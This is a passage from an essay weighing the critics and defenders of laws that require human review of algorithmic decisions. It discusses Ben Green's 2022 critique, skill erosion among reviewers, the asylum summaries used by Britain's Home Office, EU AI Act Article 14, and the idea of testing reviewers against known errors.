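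Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on such rules. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for mistakes onto the person who signs. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

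Mitchell and colleagues add that review may get worse over time because relying on AI erodes the skills reviewers need. They note that official frameworks describe what overseers must do but include little about whether people can realistically do it.

Defenders of human review accept much of this but reply that it shows only that *badly designed* review fails. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, because they want developers and employers to redesign oversight rather than abandon it. The defenders can point to the physicians who did better with traffic lights, and to Swedish screening, where radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. They can also fairly ask what the alternative is. Nobody would catch the apixaban error if the anaesthetist were removed, and without the summary she would have fifteen minutes to read 340 pages.

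The critics have the stronger case about rules that merely require a reviewer to be present. Britain's asylum summaries show the problem, although the Act does not apply there. The minister gave an assurance that caseworkers must read all the evidence, but the Home Office has published no catch rate to show how well they do this. The defenders are right that organisations can measure and improve a catch rate, so both sides could agree on testing reviewers with known errors before relying on their signatures.

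They would still disagree about what the agency should do before the results came in. Green's view is that the agency should wait, because it has not yet shown that its safeguard works. Article 14 requires a design that makes effective oversight possible, but it sets no minimum catch rate.
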